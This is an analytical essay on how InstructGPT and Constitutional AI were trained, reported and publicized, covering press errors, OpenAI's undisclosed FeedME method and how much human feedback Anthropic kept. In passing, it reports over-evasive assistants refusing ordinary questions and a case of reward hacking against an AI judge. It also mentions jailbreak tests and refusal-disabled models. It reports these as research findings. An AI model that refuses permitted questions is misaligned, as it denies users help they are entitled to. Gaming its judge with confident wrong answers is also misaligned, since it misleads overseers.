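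MIT Technology Review opened with a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. It reported that, by the company's account, the new version "does away with some of the most toxic issues" of its predecessor, although OpenAI had reported only small decreases in toxicity. The article reduced the misuse caveat to a short clause, saying that the model behaves better "unless explicitly told not to do so". It also explained that earlier attempts to filter offensive text out of the training data could make models perform less well, and that OpenAI had avoided this problem by starting from a fully trained GPT-3. However, OpenAI's method also lowered some scores.

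VentureBeat's coverage was the most thorough. It quoted Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI, who called the performance impressive and correctly expected RLHF to become a standard method for many tasks. VentureBeat itself objected that OpenAI had not investigated how its contractors might have introduced bias. It pointed out that people of different backgrounds disagree about what is toxic, and that the average annotator is likely to label phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic. The objection is a little harsh, since Ouyang and colleagues had surveyed the contractors and tested a second group of them, but it mostly holds because neither the survey nor the test measured bias.

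### Fortune and the size of InstructGPT

Kahn wrote in Fortune that InstructGPT was "a much smaller piece of software" than GPT-3, handling some 1.5 billion variables at a time compared with 175 billion, and that this made it easier and cheaper to train. Kahn's main mistake was to treat the smallest InstructGPT model, the one in the headline comparison, as if it were the only one. InstructGPT was a family of models in three sizes, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. The figure for the smallest model was also slightly wrong and should have been 1.3 billion.

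The mistake gives a false impression of the models' cost. OpenAI made each InstructGPT model by giving extra training to a GPT-3 model of the same size. The 175-billion-parameter version therefore cost as much to build as GPT-3, plus a small amount for the extra training, and it was no smaller to run.

It also gives the wrong idea of what customers were getting. OpenAI sold the instruction-following models in several sizes, and the top model, text-davinci-001, belonged to the full-size line. Prices ran from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, according to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, a report on the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Kahn wrote that customers could still choose "the larger GPT-3", as if the new default were a smaller replacement.

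Other outlets made the same mistake but gave the right number. Tech Brew described InstructGPT as 100 times smaller than GPT-3, and PC Gamer said it had 1.3 billion parameters. VentureBeat correctly wrote that "small InstructGPT models" beat GPT-3. OpenAI's tweet probably contributed to the confusion.

Kahn makes a second mistake about the training, saying that InstructGPT generates responses, predicts which one a person would prefer, and outputs that one. This describes a different technique, in which a system picks the best of several drafts each time someone uses it. RLHF uses the reward model during training, and the finished model writes an answer without it.

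The same article contains some of the frankest caveats in the coverage, all from Leike. He told Kahn that the model "will still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic," and that it could still produce violent prose and false information. He also warned that because it followed instructions so well, someone could very easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. Kahn was the only one of these journalists to report, relaying Leike's account of the tests, that InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. A Fortune reader therefore got a more accurate picture of the model's capabilities than someone who read only the opening of the post Leike had co-written, but a less accurate picture of its toxicity, because Kahn wrote that InstructGPT was "so much less likely to run off-the-rails" than GPT-3.

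DisinfoLab, a student-led think tank at the College of William & Mary, independently tested the released model on 1,645 text completions about religion, race, gender and sexuality, as it had done with GPT-3. Three of its members reported the results in March 2022 in Diplomatic Courier's *OpenAI's Fix for GPT-3 Proves Problematic*. The share of completions that were negative about the group fell from 43.83% with GPT-3 to 38.36% with the new model. Completions about religion improved most, while those about gender and sexuality became slightly worse. For comparison, 30.15% of Google's search suggestions were negative. The test was simple, with students sorting completions into three categories, but "small decreases" seems about right as a description of the results.

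The Diplomatic Courier article also misquotes OpenAI's main caveat. Lowe and Leike had admitted that the models generate sexual and violent content "without explicit prompting". The article printed this as "with explicit prompting", a much milder admission that the models do so on request.

The students made another error in the article, though it was hardly their fault. They wrote that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model with RLHF, and suggested that its "reinforcement learning team" might have paid special attention to religious bias. According to OpenAI's later documentation, the company had not used reinforcement learning on the models it was selling at the time.

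### Footnote B and the model index

Lowe and Leike write in the post that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default on OpenAI's API, the paid service through which customers use its models. In footnote B, they add that the deployed models are "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback data, using "a similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI would describe in a forthcoming publication.

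In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI published a "model index for researchers" that gave the training methods of many of the models on its API. The page is no longer on OpenAI's site, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of how well models summarize, reproduces two of the entries in an appendix. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The index called this method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", and also listed text-davinci-001 and two smaller models in the same series under it. Only text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, was trained with the reward model and PPO that the InstructGPT paper describes. Scale, the company that supplied the human feedback, called it "a true"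 RLHF model in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*

In FeedME, people rate finished responses, OpenAI discards every response below the top mark, and the model learns to imitate the rest. No reward model is used. A response rated 6 is discarded just like one rated 1, so the model learns to avoid bad responses only by imitating good ones. In RLHF, a reward model scores every new response the model writes during training, good or bad.

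There is still a family resemblance, which one equation makes clear. The standard rule for raising the average reward $R$ of a model's responses is to adjust its parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the change that makes response $y$ more likely. Let $R$ be 1 for a response rated 7 out of 7 and 0 for any other. Then only the top-rated responses count, and the rule says to make each of them more likely, which is also what imitation does. So imitating one's own best answers amounts to a crude step of reinforcement learning. But this holds only if the model in training wrote the answers. Leike, asked about it later, said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", probably with very few from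 models that had had no extra training. Some of those earlier models may themselves have had RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 learned from RLHF at second hand. Leike did not say.

"Similar" is defensible, since both methods use human ratings to select good outputs, but "slightly different" is much harder to accept in a post where OpenAI names reinforcement learning from human feedback as its "core technique". The paper's win rates are for models trained with PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues had found those clearly better than models trained by imitating demonstrations. FeedME falls somewhere between the two, and OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote how it compared or why it was chosen. The best evidence in the launch coverage that customers liked the models they received is Leike's statement to VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before it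 became the default.

### How researchers came to blame RLHF

For most of 2022, people who studied OpenAI's models assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The best-known example is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but the title was later corrected.

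Mode collapse here means that a model keeps producing nearly the same output when many would do. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it repeatedly generated the reply that there was no one answer to the question, often giving each successive word a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci, the original GPT-3, spread its choices fairly evenly. Its simulated rolls of a fair die were also biased toward some numbers. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, led to nonsense before the answers became varied.

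Janus attributed all this to RLHF, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus describes talking "for months to dozens of people" about odd behavior "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and apologizes for helping to spread a "misinformation cascade". Janus had discovered footnote B only that day, nearly ten months after OpenAI published it. The body of the original post is unchanged, including a question about why RLHF made the model so bad at choosing random numbers, but a note at the top tells readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF.

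The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a direct test, which another Conjecture researcher reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which had actually been trained with RLHF. Across several prompts, no model's output was consistently the most varied. In one of Janus's examples, a story about a lawyer for an AI, the narrator kept walking out. The narrator also left in six of ten completions from plain davinci. One possible explanation for the difference is that RLHF includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

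Commenters also pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a newer model, code-davinci-002. Some of the contrast Janus saw could have come from the difference in base models.

Despite this evidence, RLHF may well narrow what a model writes. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that text-davinci-003 was far harder to steer than its predecessor when asked for poetry, and that measuring the spread of a single next word misses cases where every story reaches the same ending by a different route. The post's author agreed that this sameness was hard to measure and denied having meant that Janus's results were wrong. Janus had also pointed to an older OpenAI experiment in which a model trained too hard against a reward model wrote every summary to one template. The famous examples, however, came from a model trained another way, and the follow-up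 post notes that several later posts still assumed the connection to RLHF.

### Whether OpenAI lied

In February 2025 the matter came up again in a LessWrong thread titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The poster had thought of OpenAI as deceitful in business but honest about research, and now considered this "a pretty definitive case of lying". One respondent disputed the word "lying", arguing that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, although anyone who didn't read its documentation very carefully could easily believe so. The respondent conceded that the company had done little to correct the impression, while individual researchers had.

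In response, the accuser asked for the name of one person who had *not* made the mistake between the January announcement and the model index. Leike's correction on Twitter did not count, the accuser said, because it came afterwards. The accuser maintained that OpenAI had lied, or had at least been extremely misleading, for ten months, but was less sure about the period after the index.

"Lied" is too strong, because OpenAI disclosed the relevant fact in the launch post itself, attached to the sentence it qualified. But the accuser's challenge is a good one. Dozens of specialists missed the disclosure for ten months, so it did not serve its purpose, and its wording would have misled even those who found it, since nobody would guess from "slightly different" that the reinforcement learning was gone. OpenAI's naming made things worse. Ouyang and colleagues used the name InstructGPT for models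 trained with RLHF, but text-davinci-002 was still described in the model index as "an InstructGPT model", according to Yutong's quotation in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a thread on a Microsoft support forum.

OpenAI scheduled the text-davinci models for retirement on 4 January 2024. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described their replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, as trained "similarly" to the earlier Instruct models and referred customers to the January 2022 launch post for details.

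## The Constitutional AI paper: how much human feedback remained

InstructGPT would help a user shoplift. Anthropic had also encountered the opposite fault in its earlier assistant, which had learned from human judgments of harm to refuse controversial questions. After one objectionable question, it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues hoped to avoid both faults by having a language model, instead of people, judge which answers were harmful.

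The Constitutional AI paper says in its abstract that "the only human oversight" comes from a list of rules or principles. This is too broad, because the training also used 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The narrower claim in the sentence just before it, that no human labels identified harmful outputs, is accurate. Crowdworkers did prefer the new assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, as the introduction says, but the instructions they were given favored the new assistant.

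### One prompt from start to finish

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful, with no training against harm. Bai and colleagues gave it the shoplifting prompt from the InstructGPT paper. The model recommended going when the store was busy and taking small things such as candy, gum and batteries. They then added a written request for the model to criticize its answer, and another for it to rewrite the answer accordingly. The model wrote that its answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. In the revision, it advised against theft and suggested food banks.

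The researchers did this four times per prompt, each time drawing the two requests at random from a set of 16 pairs. Later rounds added little. In its second critique, the model called the answer perfect. In its fourth, it wrote that such frank discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children, probably because the request drawn was about age-appropriate content.

In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the team taught a pretrained model with no assistant training to imitate the revisions from all four rounds. They mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful.

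In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model, the feedback model, compares them. For the shoplifting prompt, the feedback model would receive the question, both answers and one of 16 further principles, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. It then completes a multiple-choice question with (A) or (B). The researchers use the probabilities it gives the two options as the label, for example 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B), rather than recording only the preferred answer.

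The team trains a preference model on these labels and the human comparisons of helpfulness, then uses ordinary RLHF. The finished model replied to a user who asked about shoplifting that stealing is never okay, suggested assistance programs and offered support. Anthropic's comparison model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, replied that it was sorry and wouldn't respond.

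### What people still supplied

| Part of the training | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote critiques and revisions | Comparisons of helpfulness, through RLHF | Its answers, critiques and revisions |
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for the preference model | 135,296, on helpfulness | 182,831, on harmlessness |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
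| Instructions | 16 pairs of requests, 16 principles for comparison, some worked examples | None |

People made about 43% of the comparisons that trained the preference model. Bai and colleagues write that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, so the human comparisons they kept would have been plenty for an ordinary RLHF project. The abstract's final claim, that AI behavior can be controlled with "far fewer human labels", is fair only in comparison with Anthropic's earlier practice of collecting human labels for harm too.

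The team also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, a technique called chain of thought. This version depended slightly more on human feedback, because its feedback model was the helpful RLHF model rather than a plain pretrained one.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction that the preference model is a human/AI hybrid, and in the discussion that they still relied on human labels for helpfulness. They expected that a pretrained model and extensive prompting could replace those labels too, but left this for later work. The abstract's claim about "the only human oversight" is true only if it means oversight of harmfulness. A charitable reader could take it that way, since the sentence before it is about harmfulness.

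Some readers missed the condition. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on what annotators' judgments are for, states that Constitutional AI has no annotators. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) correctly describes a reward model trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

The narrower claim holds up well. The model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness was more harmful than the one trained on both kinds of human label, so the harmlessness must have come mostly from the constitutional steps. The worked examples that showed the models how to do their task are a small exception. One includes a pre-written critique that identifies a harmful output, saying that the assistant "made a serious mistake" in helping someone burn down a house for the insurance. But there were only a handful of these examples, compared with 182,831 labels.

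A more substantial objection is that the researchers rewrote some principles when the model became too accusatory, and judged the improvement by reading its answers. They say that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Many of the 16 are near-duplicates. One is to choose the response most like what Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. Using more principles did not significantly change the revisions' harmlessness, as scored by a preference model, but the team found that it made the revisions more varied.

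Replacing human judges of harm makes sense only if a model can judge harm well. To test this, Anthropic's researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers, decided which answer in each pair was better, and compared language models with a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. With chain of thought, their largest language model, at 52 billion parameters, came close to the preference model, and the trend suggested that larger ones would be competitive. The case for AI judges therefore rested partly on a forecast, and a test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is consistent with it. On 240 multiple-choice questions about what a constitution requires, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the right answer 94.2% of the time without seeing the constitution and 98.3% with it.

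### Did AI feedback beat human feedback?

Crowdworkers compared the models by holding open-ended conversations and choosing between two models' answers at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots, taken at different points in training from models of different sizes. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so the average is about 680 harmlessness comparisons per snapshot, and sampling error is not the main concern.

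The main worry is that Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The RLHF baseline had learned from earlier human labels, for which Anthropic had asked workers only about harm. A flat refusal is a safe choice by that standard, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers therefore judged the baseline by a different standard from the one it had learned. Anthropic also used different workers, mostly from Upwork and Amazon's MTurk for the earlier labels and from Surge AI for the new tests.

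A made-up case shows how much such an instruction can matter. Suppose two models never give a harmful answer, but one evades 40% of the questions and the other evades none. Workers who look only at harm would split evenly between them. Workers with the new instructions would choose the non-evasive model on that 40% and on half of the rest, so it would win 70% of the time. It would then lead by almost 150 Elo points in "harmlessness", although the two models are equally harmless.

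The baseline's harmlessness score in the crowdworkers' comparisons fell during the later stages of its training, and the team suspected that it was becoming more evasive. Bai and colleagues also ran a second test that did not reward openness. They generated 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts and had a language model score the harmfulness of every answer from 0 to 4. They had trained this model on ratings from crowdworkers who had tried to provoke harmful answers. By this measure the baseline grew steadily less harmful during training, as the constitutional models did. The team warns that the scores may be poorly calibrated, since workers differ in how they use such a scale. Still, the change in the crowdworkers' instructions is the obvious explanation for why the two measures disagree about the baseline.

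The paper also describes the harmlessness of the constitutional models in different ways. In the results section, Bai and colleagues call them "significantly more harmless" than the RLHF models. In an appendix comparing sample answers, they call the chain-of-thought version "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive". The appendix's description is probably more accurate.

Less evasion is an improvement. Asked about the best career path for a woman, the baseline said it couldn't respond, while the constitutional model gave an ordinary answer about following one's interests. The paper supports its claim that the new model is "virtually never evasive" with samples like this one, not a count. It was also reasonable for Anthropic to tell raters what it now wanted. The team disclosed the change in a figure caption, a footnote and a separate discussion, and the claim in the introduction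 specifies "previously collected" human labels.

The claim as stated is therefore supported. The paper did not test the broader claim that AI feedback works better than human feedback. Testing it would have required collecting new human labels under the new instructions and training a new RLHF model on them.

### Caveats in a paper without a limitations section

The paper has no section titled "limitations", so its caveats are scattered through the results, the footnotes and two closing subsections on future directions and broader impacts. One caveat is the word "relatively" in the introduction, which describes the assistant as "relatively harmless" where the abstract describes it as "harmless". The evidence supports the introduction's wording, since Elo scores only compare models with one another.

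Models trained for too long became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. This is overoptimization of a reward that came from an AI judge instead of a human one. The team reduced it by rewording principles and using all 16 of them, but traces remain in the paper's samples. In one, the model was asked whether one can trust Asians, and it called the question offensive and recommended therapy.

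Bai and colleagues found that the critiques, even those from their largest model, were often inaccurate or overstated. When they compared revisions made with and without a critique, the critique helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. They kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, although an inaccurate critique is of doubtful value for that.

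Chain of thought brought a more technical problem. After reasoning its way to an answer, the feedback model was nearly certain of it, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, and training on such labels produced extreme responses. The team's remedy was to force every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. A short calculation shows how drastic this is. If the label gives answer (A) a probability $p$, the preference model's loss for that pair is smallest when its two scores differ by

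$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.99$ the difference is 4.6, and for $p = 0.6$ it is 0.41. After the restriction, the labels still show which answer is better but rarely by how much, so the language model gains little from giving extreme answers. The team also tried a range of 20% to 80%, which helped less. The restriction does not apply to the version without chain of thought, whose probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

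Chain of thought made the final models seem only slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The abstract's claim that this kind of reasoning can improve "human-judged performance" is true only for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues list robustness as a remaining issue, meaning whether a model can be made essentially immune to people who try to provoke harmful answers. They also point out that their method makes it easier to train harmful models on purpose and to release models that people have not observed closely. The second risk follows from the method's main attraction, which is that it doesn't need workers to label harmful answers, because those workers would also see what the model does.

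### Later comparisons with human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) observed that Anthropic had not directly compared human and AI feedback, and they made that comparison on three tasks. They trained the smallest version of the PaLM 2 model, once with human labels and once with labels from the largest version. Human evaluators then judged the results.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | Supervised model |
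|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the supervised model, summaries | 71% | 73% | – |
| Wins against the supervised model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless answers, harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is a tie in both cases.

The harmlessness result is better evidence for AI feedback than Anthropic's own result. Evaluators rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful, so a refusal by the RLHF model would have counted in its favor, yet it still scored 12 points lower than the model trained with AI feedback. However, the RLHF model's human labels came from Anthropic's earlier published data, so the result may reflect the quality of that dataset. A harmless rate also doesn't measure whether a model is still useful.

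Lee and colleagues used labeling prompts that resembled instructions for human raters, rather than a constitution. The AI labels matched human preferences in up to 78% of the summary comparisons, and the team compared this with an agreement rate of 73–77% among people. This somewhat overstates how well the AI did, because the team had kept only comparisons where the human annotator was highly confident. For dialogue, the best prompts reached 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

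AI labels were useful even when they often differed from human ones. When the smallest PaLM 2 labeled summaries, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, yet the model trained on its labels beat the supervised model in 68% of comparisons. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. It also warned that AI labels could pass on the labeling model's biases, and recommended trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but inherits many of the same problems.

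The comparisons may also be unnecessary, because a model strong enough to judge answers can also write them for a weaker model to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular open models had usually learned to imitate GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The apparent benefit of feedback might therefore come from switching to a better teacher.

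They tested this by training several open models in three ways on the same set of prompts. The first was to train on GPT-3.5's answers. The second was to do so for a tenth of the prompts, then use DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest. The third was to train only on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. Feedback usually raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every model, and adding feedback after that helped little or not at all. The pattern was similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. These results came despite a setup that favored feedback, since the same model supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

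As a possible explanation, Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback can only select the best of what the weaker model already writes, so if none of its answers is very good, imitating a stronger model improves it more. They simulated this with 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers centered on the 80th percentile and a student whose answers started near the 40th. The student improved with feedback, but much less than it did with imitation.

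Their result applies less to the original Constitutional AI, because they measured how well models follow instructions, not how harmless they are, and because Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model learned from models of its own size rather than from a stronger one. They also caution against applying the finding to human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. They still consider AI feedback promising if the preference data contain good enough answers.

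### Constitutions on small models

Most independent tests of the constitutional method have used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Anthropic's had 52 billion. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both stages to Llama 3-8B, with DPO in place of PPO. The model revised its own answers for the first stage, and GPT-4o labeled about 6,000 pairs for the second. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The abstract gives the relative reduction, 40.8%, but attributes it to MT-Bench, which tests helpfulness. The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn of the conversation.

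The trained model also tended to repeat polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions it had learned from, and concluded that self-improvement, like reasoning, emerges only in larger models. One model of one size is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since removing the emojis from the data might have solved the problem. The training was also only partly self-improvement, since a much stronger model did the labeling.

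Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without any training. They disabled the refusal mechanism in four small models and gave them 90 harmful prompts. Two models based on Llama removed much of the harm when they revised their answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mostly because they failed to notice the harm when critiquing their answers, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. But disabling refusals had damaged Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 more than the Llama-based models. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, so the difference in results may be weak evidence about the models as released.

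In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model follows the particular principles it was trained on, which neither of the other two studies did. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B on comparisons labeled according to 58 of Anthropic's principles, then used another copy of Llama-3-8B to judge whether the trained model's answer or the original's better satisfied each principle. Across all 58, the trained model won only 45.5% of the time. It did better on concrete prohibitions, such as a principle against aggression (62.7%), and much worse on broad ideals, such as one about putting humanity first (24.7%).

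Yet the same model had become safer by standard tests. Its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) rose from 0.447 to 0.580, and it refused fewer harmless requests. A version trained on just 15 of the principles scored 0.679 against jailbreaks, which fits Anthropic's finding that the number of principles matters little. So a constitution can make a model safer even if the model doesn't follow the text very closely. The judge was weak, though, because in a separate test its choices under a given principle matched people's preferences only 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

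Larger models do better on this kind of test. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against principles published by their developers or others. Language models acting as judges found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Claude's Constitution, a later list from Anthropic, in an average of 84% of cases. The auditors deliberately chose prompts that produced a mix of good and bad answers, so this figure isn't a success rate for everyday use. It also doesn't show that constitutional training was responsible, because the audit covered finished products rather than training methods. The judges were sometimes far too literal. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because one of OpenAI's principles asks for generic advice in emergencies.

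Such weaknesses in a judge matter more in training than in an audit, because training rewards the flawed answers the judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts on its answers. Late in training, the model answered a puzzle about the order in which a secretary types letters. It took an unsound shortcut and presented its wrong answer with great confidence, and the judge accepted it.

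## How Anthropic and the press presented Constitutional AI

On 9 May 2023, five months after the paper, Anthropic published the principles it was using to train Claude, its recently released assistant. The announcement, *Claude's Constitution* (2023), also argued for the method, and journalists based their stories on it.

The claims in the post concern both the 52-billion-parameter research model that Bai and colleagues tested and Claude, which Anthropic trained with "updated principles". Anthropic lists 58 principles for Claude, compared with the 16 that the researchers used for comparing answers. The new sources include the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow. The updated principles no longer mention King or Gandhi, and the closest remaining principle is to choose the answer that a "peaceful, ethical,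 and respectful person" would give. Results for the research model are therefore only indirect evidence about Claude, for which Anthropic gives no measurements.

### "Rather than using human feedback"

Anthropic explains that in the reinforcement-learning phase, "rather than using human feedback", the model uses AI feedback to choose the more harmless output. The paper contradicts this description of the phase, because the preference model also learned from more than 100,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. A reader who knew the paper would take the sentence to be about harmlessness only. A newcomer probably wouldn't, because Anthropic has just said that contractors "previously" picked the more helpful or more harmless of two responses, and it presents Constitutional AI as its answer to the shortcomings of that process.

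Anthropic mentions the human data only in an endnote, where it likens its work to InstructGPT and two other projects, "insofar as all of these use human data to train more aligned language models". It copied the note almost word for word from the paper, including the phrase "This paper", and doesn't explain what the human data was for.

Further down, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that the model "received no human data on harmlessness". This is nearly right, but the paper's claim that no human *labels* identified harmful outputs is more exact, because people had written tens of thousands of the prompts meant to provoke harm.

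The May post left out the helpfulness data, which comes from people in the paper's procedure and keeps the model usable. The omission matters because the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness data turned out to be easy to get wrong. Five months later, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) described training two smaller models by the same procedure and called the early versions "annoying". One of them answered "hey" by apologizing for its "inappropriate and harmful" previous responses, although there had been none. The preference model had been trained on so much harmlessness data that it rewarded harmless answers far more than helpful ones. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, guided by human evaluations, and wrote that the weighting mattered much more than they had expected.

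### Better than RLHF on both counts

Anthropic also writes that its method "can produce a Pareto improvement", which it explains as a win-win: the constitutional model is both more helpful and more harmless than one trained by RLHF. (Strictly, a Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse.)

The evidence is a plot of harmlessness against helpfulness, where each point is a model at one stage of training. Bai and colleagues describe it more modestly, writing that the constitutional models learn to be less harmful "at a given level of helpfulness". Elsewhere they write that the models do very well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness", which suggests that the models lost some helpfulness.

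Both descriptions can be true, because the team trained more than one kind of RLHF model. Suppose, using invented scores, that an RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless gets 100 for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness, while one trained only to be helpful gets 150 and 0. A constitutional model with 110 and 120 beats the first on both measures but is clearly less helpful than the second. Whether it is a win-win depends on which model it is compared with, and Anthropic doesn't specify this in the post. The post also doesn't mention the raters' instructions, which favored less evasive answers. The word "can" makes the claim defensible, but it is true only under conditions that a reader would have to find in the paper.

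### A successful example of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in a way that still works when people can no longer check everything, usually by having other AI systems do part of the checking. There may be too much output for people to check, or it may be too difficult for them to judge. Anthropic mentions both problems and calls Constitutional AI "a successful example" of a solution.

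Bai and colleagues write that "scaling supervision" may work *if* the supervisor's capabilities can grow in proportion to those of the system it supervises, *and* if the supervisor stays aligned with the goals people intended (italics theirs). They also warn that the approach means automating more decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them.

The experiments are good evidence that AI supervision can handle a large volume of judgments, since a model produced more comparisons of harmlessness than most projects could afford to collect from people. They are weak evidence that it can handle judgments too difficult for people. Ordinary crowdworkers could tell whether an answer about shoplifting was harmful, and crowdworkers did judge the finished models. The supervisor was also about as large as the model it supervised, so the experiments didn't show what happens when the supervisor is less capable,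 and the team didn't try a supervisor whose goals had drifted.

The claim is fair if it means that AI labels saved a lot of human labor, but it goes beyond the tests if it means that people can now oversee models more capable than themselves. Anthropic's next sentence, which calls the work "a promising result for oversight of future models", is about right.

### What the post promised about Claude

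The boldest claim is about the product, Claude, which Anthropic says "can now better handle attacks from conversational partners" and answer helpfully, "while also drastically reducing any toxicity in its answers". Anthropic gives no figure for either improvement and doesn't say what it is comparing Claude with, which could be an earlier Claude, an RLHF model or a model with no safety training.

The paper can't fill this gap because it covers a different model trained on different principles, and its main measures, preference scores and a harmfulness rating, don't isolate toxicity. Bai and colleagues also listed robustness to attacks as a remaining issue. The claim about Claude may well have been true, but it has the least published support of the four claims and is the one a customer would care about most.

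Anthropic also writes that people can easily inspect "the principles the AI system is following". People can inspect the principles that Anthropic trained it on, which is a real advantage over human labels. Bai and colleagues point out that these labels often stay private, and that even when they are public, nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. But reading the principles doesn't show whether the system follows them, and in October 2023 Anthropic still listed tests of "how faithfully models reflect their constitutions" as future work.

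The October experiment gives some reason to wonder how much a constitution's text matters. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and the team turned the ones with broad support into a constitution that shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. The team then trained one model on each constitution. People found no significant difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness, and both did equally well on tests of language and math. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, though the team called the difference small. Perhaps two sensible constitutions prescribe much the same behavior, or perhaps training conveys only the gist. The team also said it was probably a mistake to use the same prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to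 those prompts.

The same team found the training "more complicated than we thought" and doubted they could have done it without close help from the original developers. In May, Anthropic had written that it was "relatively easy" to modify models trained this way, usually by adding a principle against any behavior the developers disliked.

Still, the May post has more caveats than most product announcements. Anthropic writes that the approach isn't perfect, that its constitution is "neither finalized nor is it likely the best it can be", and that the selection of principles reflects its own choices. It admits that some models became "judgmental or annoying", and that long, specific principles tended to work worse than short, broad ones. It also writes that "Constitutions aren't a panacea". Most of these caveats are about which principles to write and who should choose them. A reader would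 not learn from them about the human labels or the missing figures for Claude.

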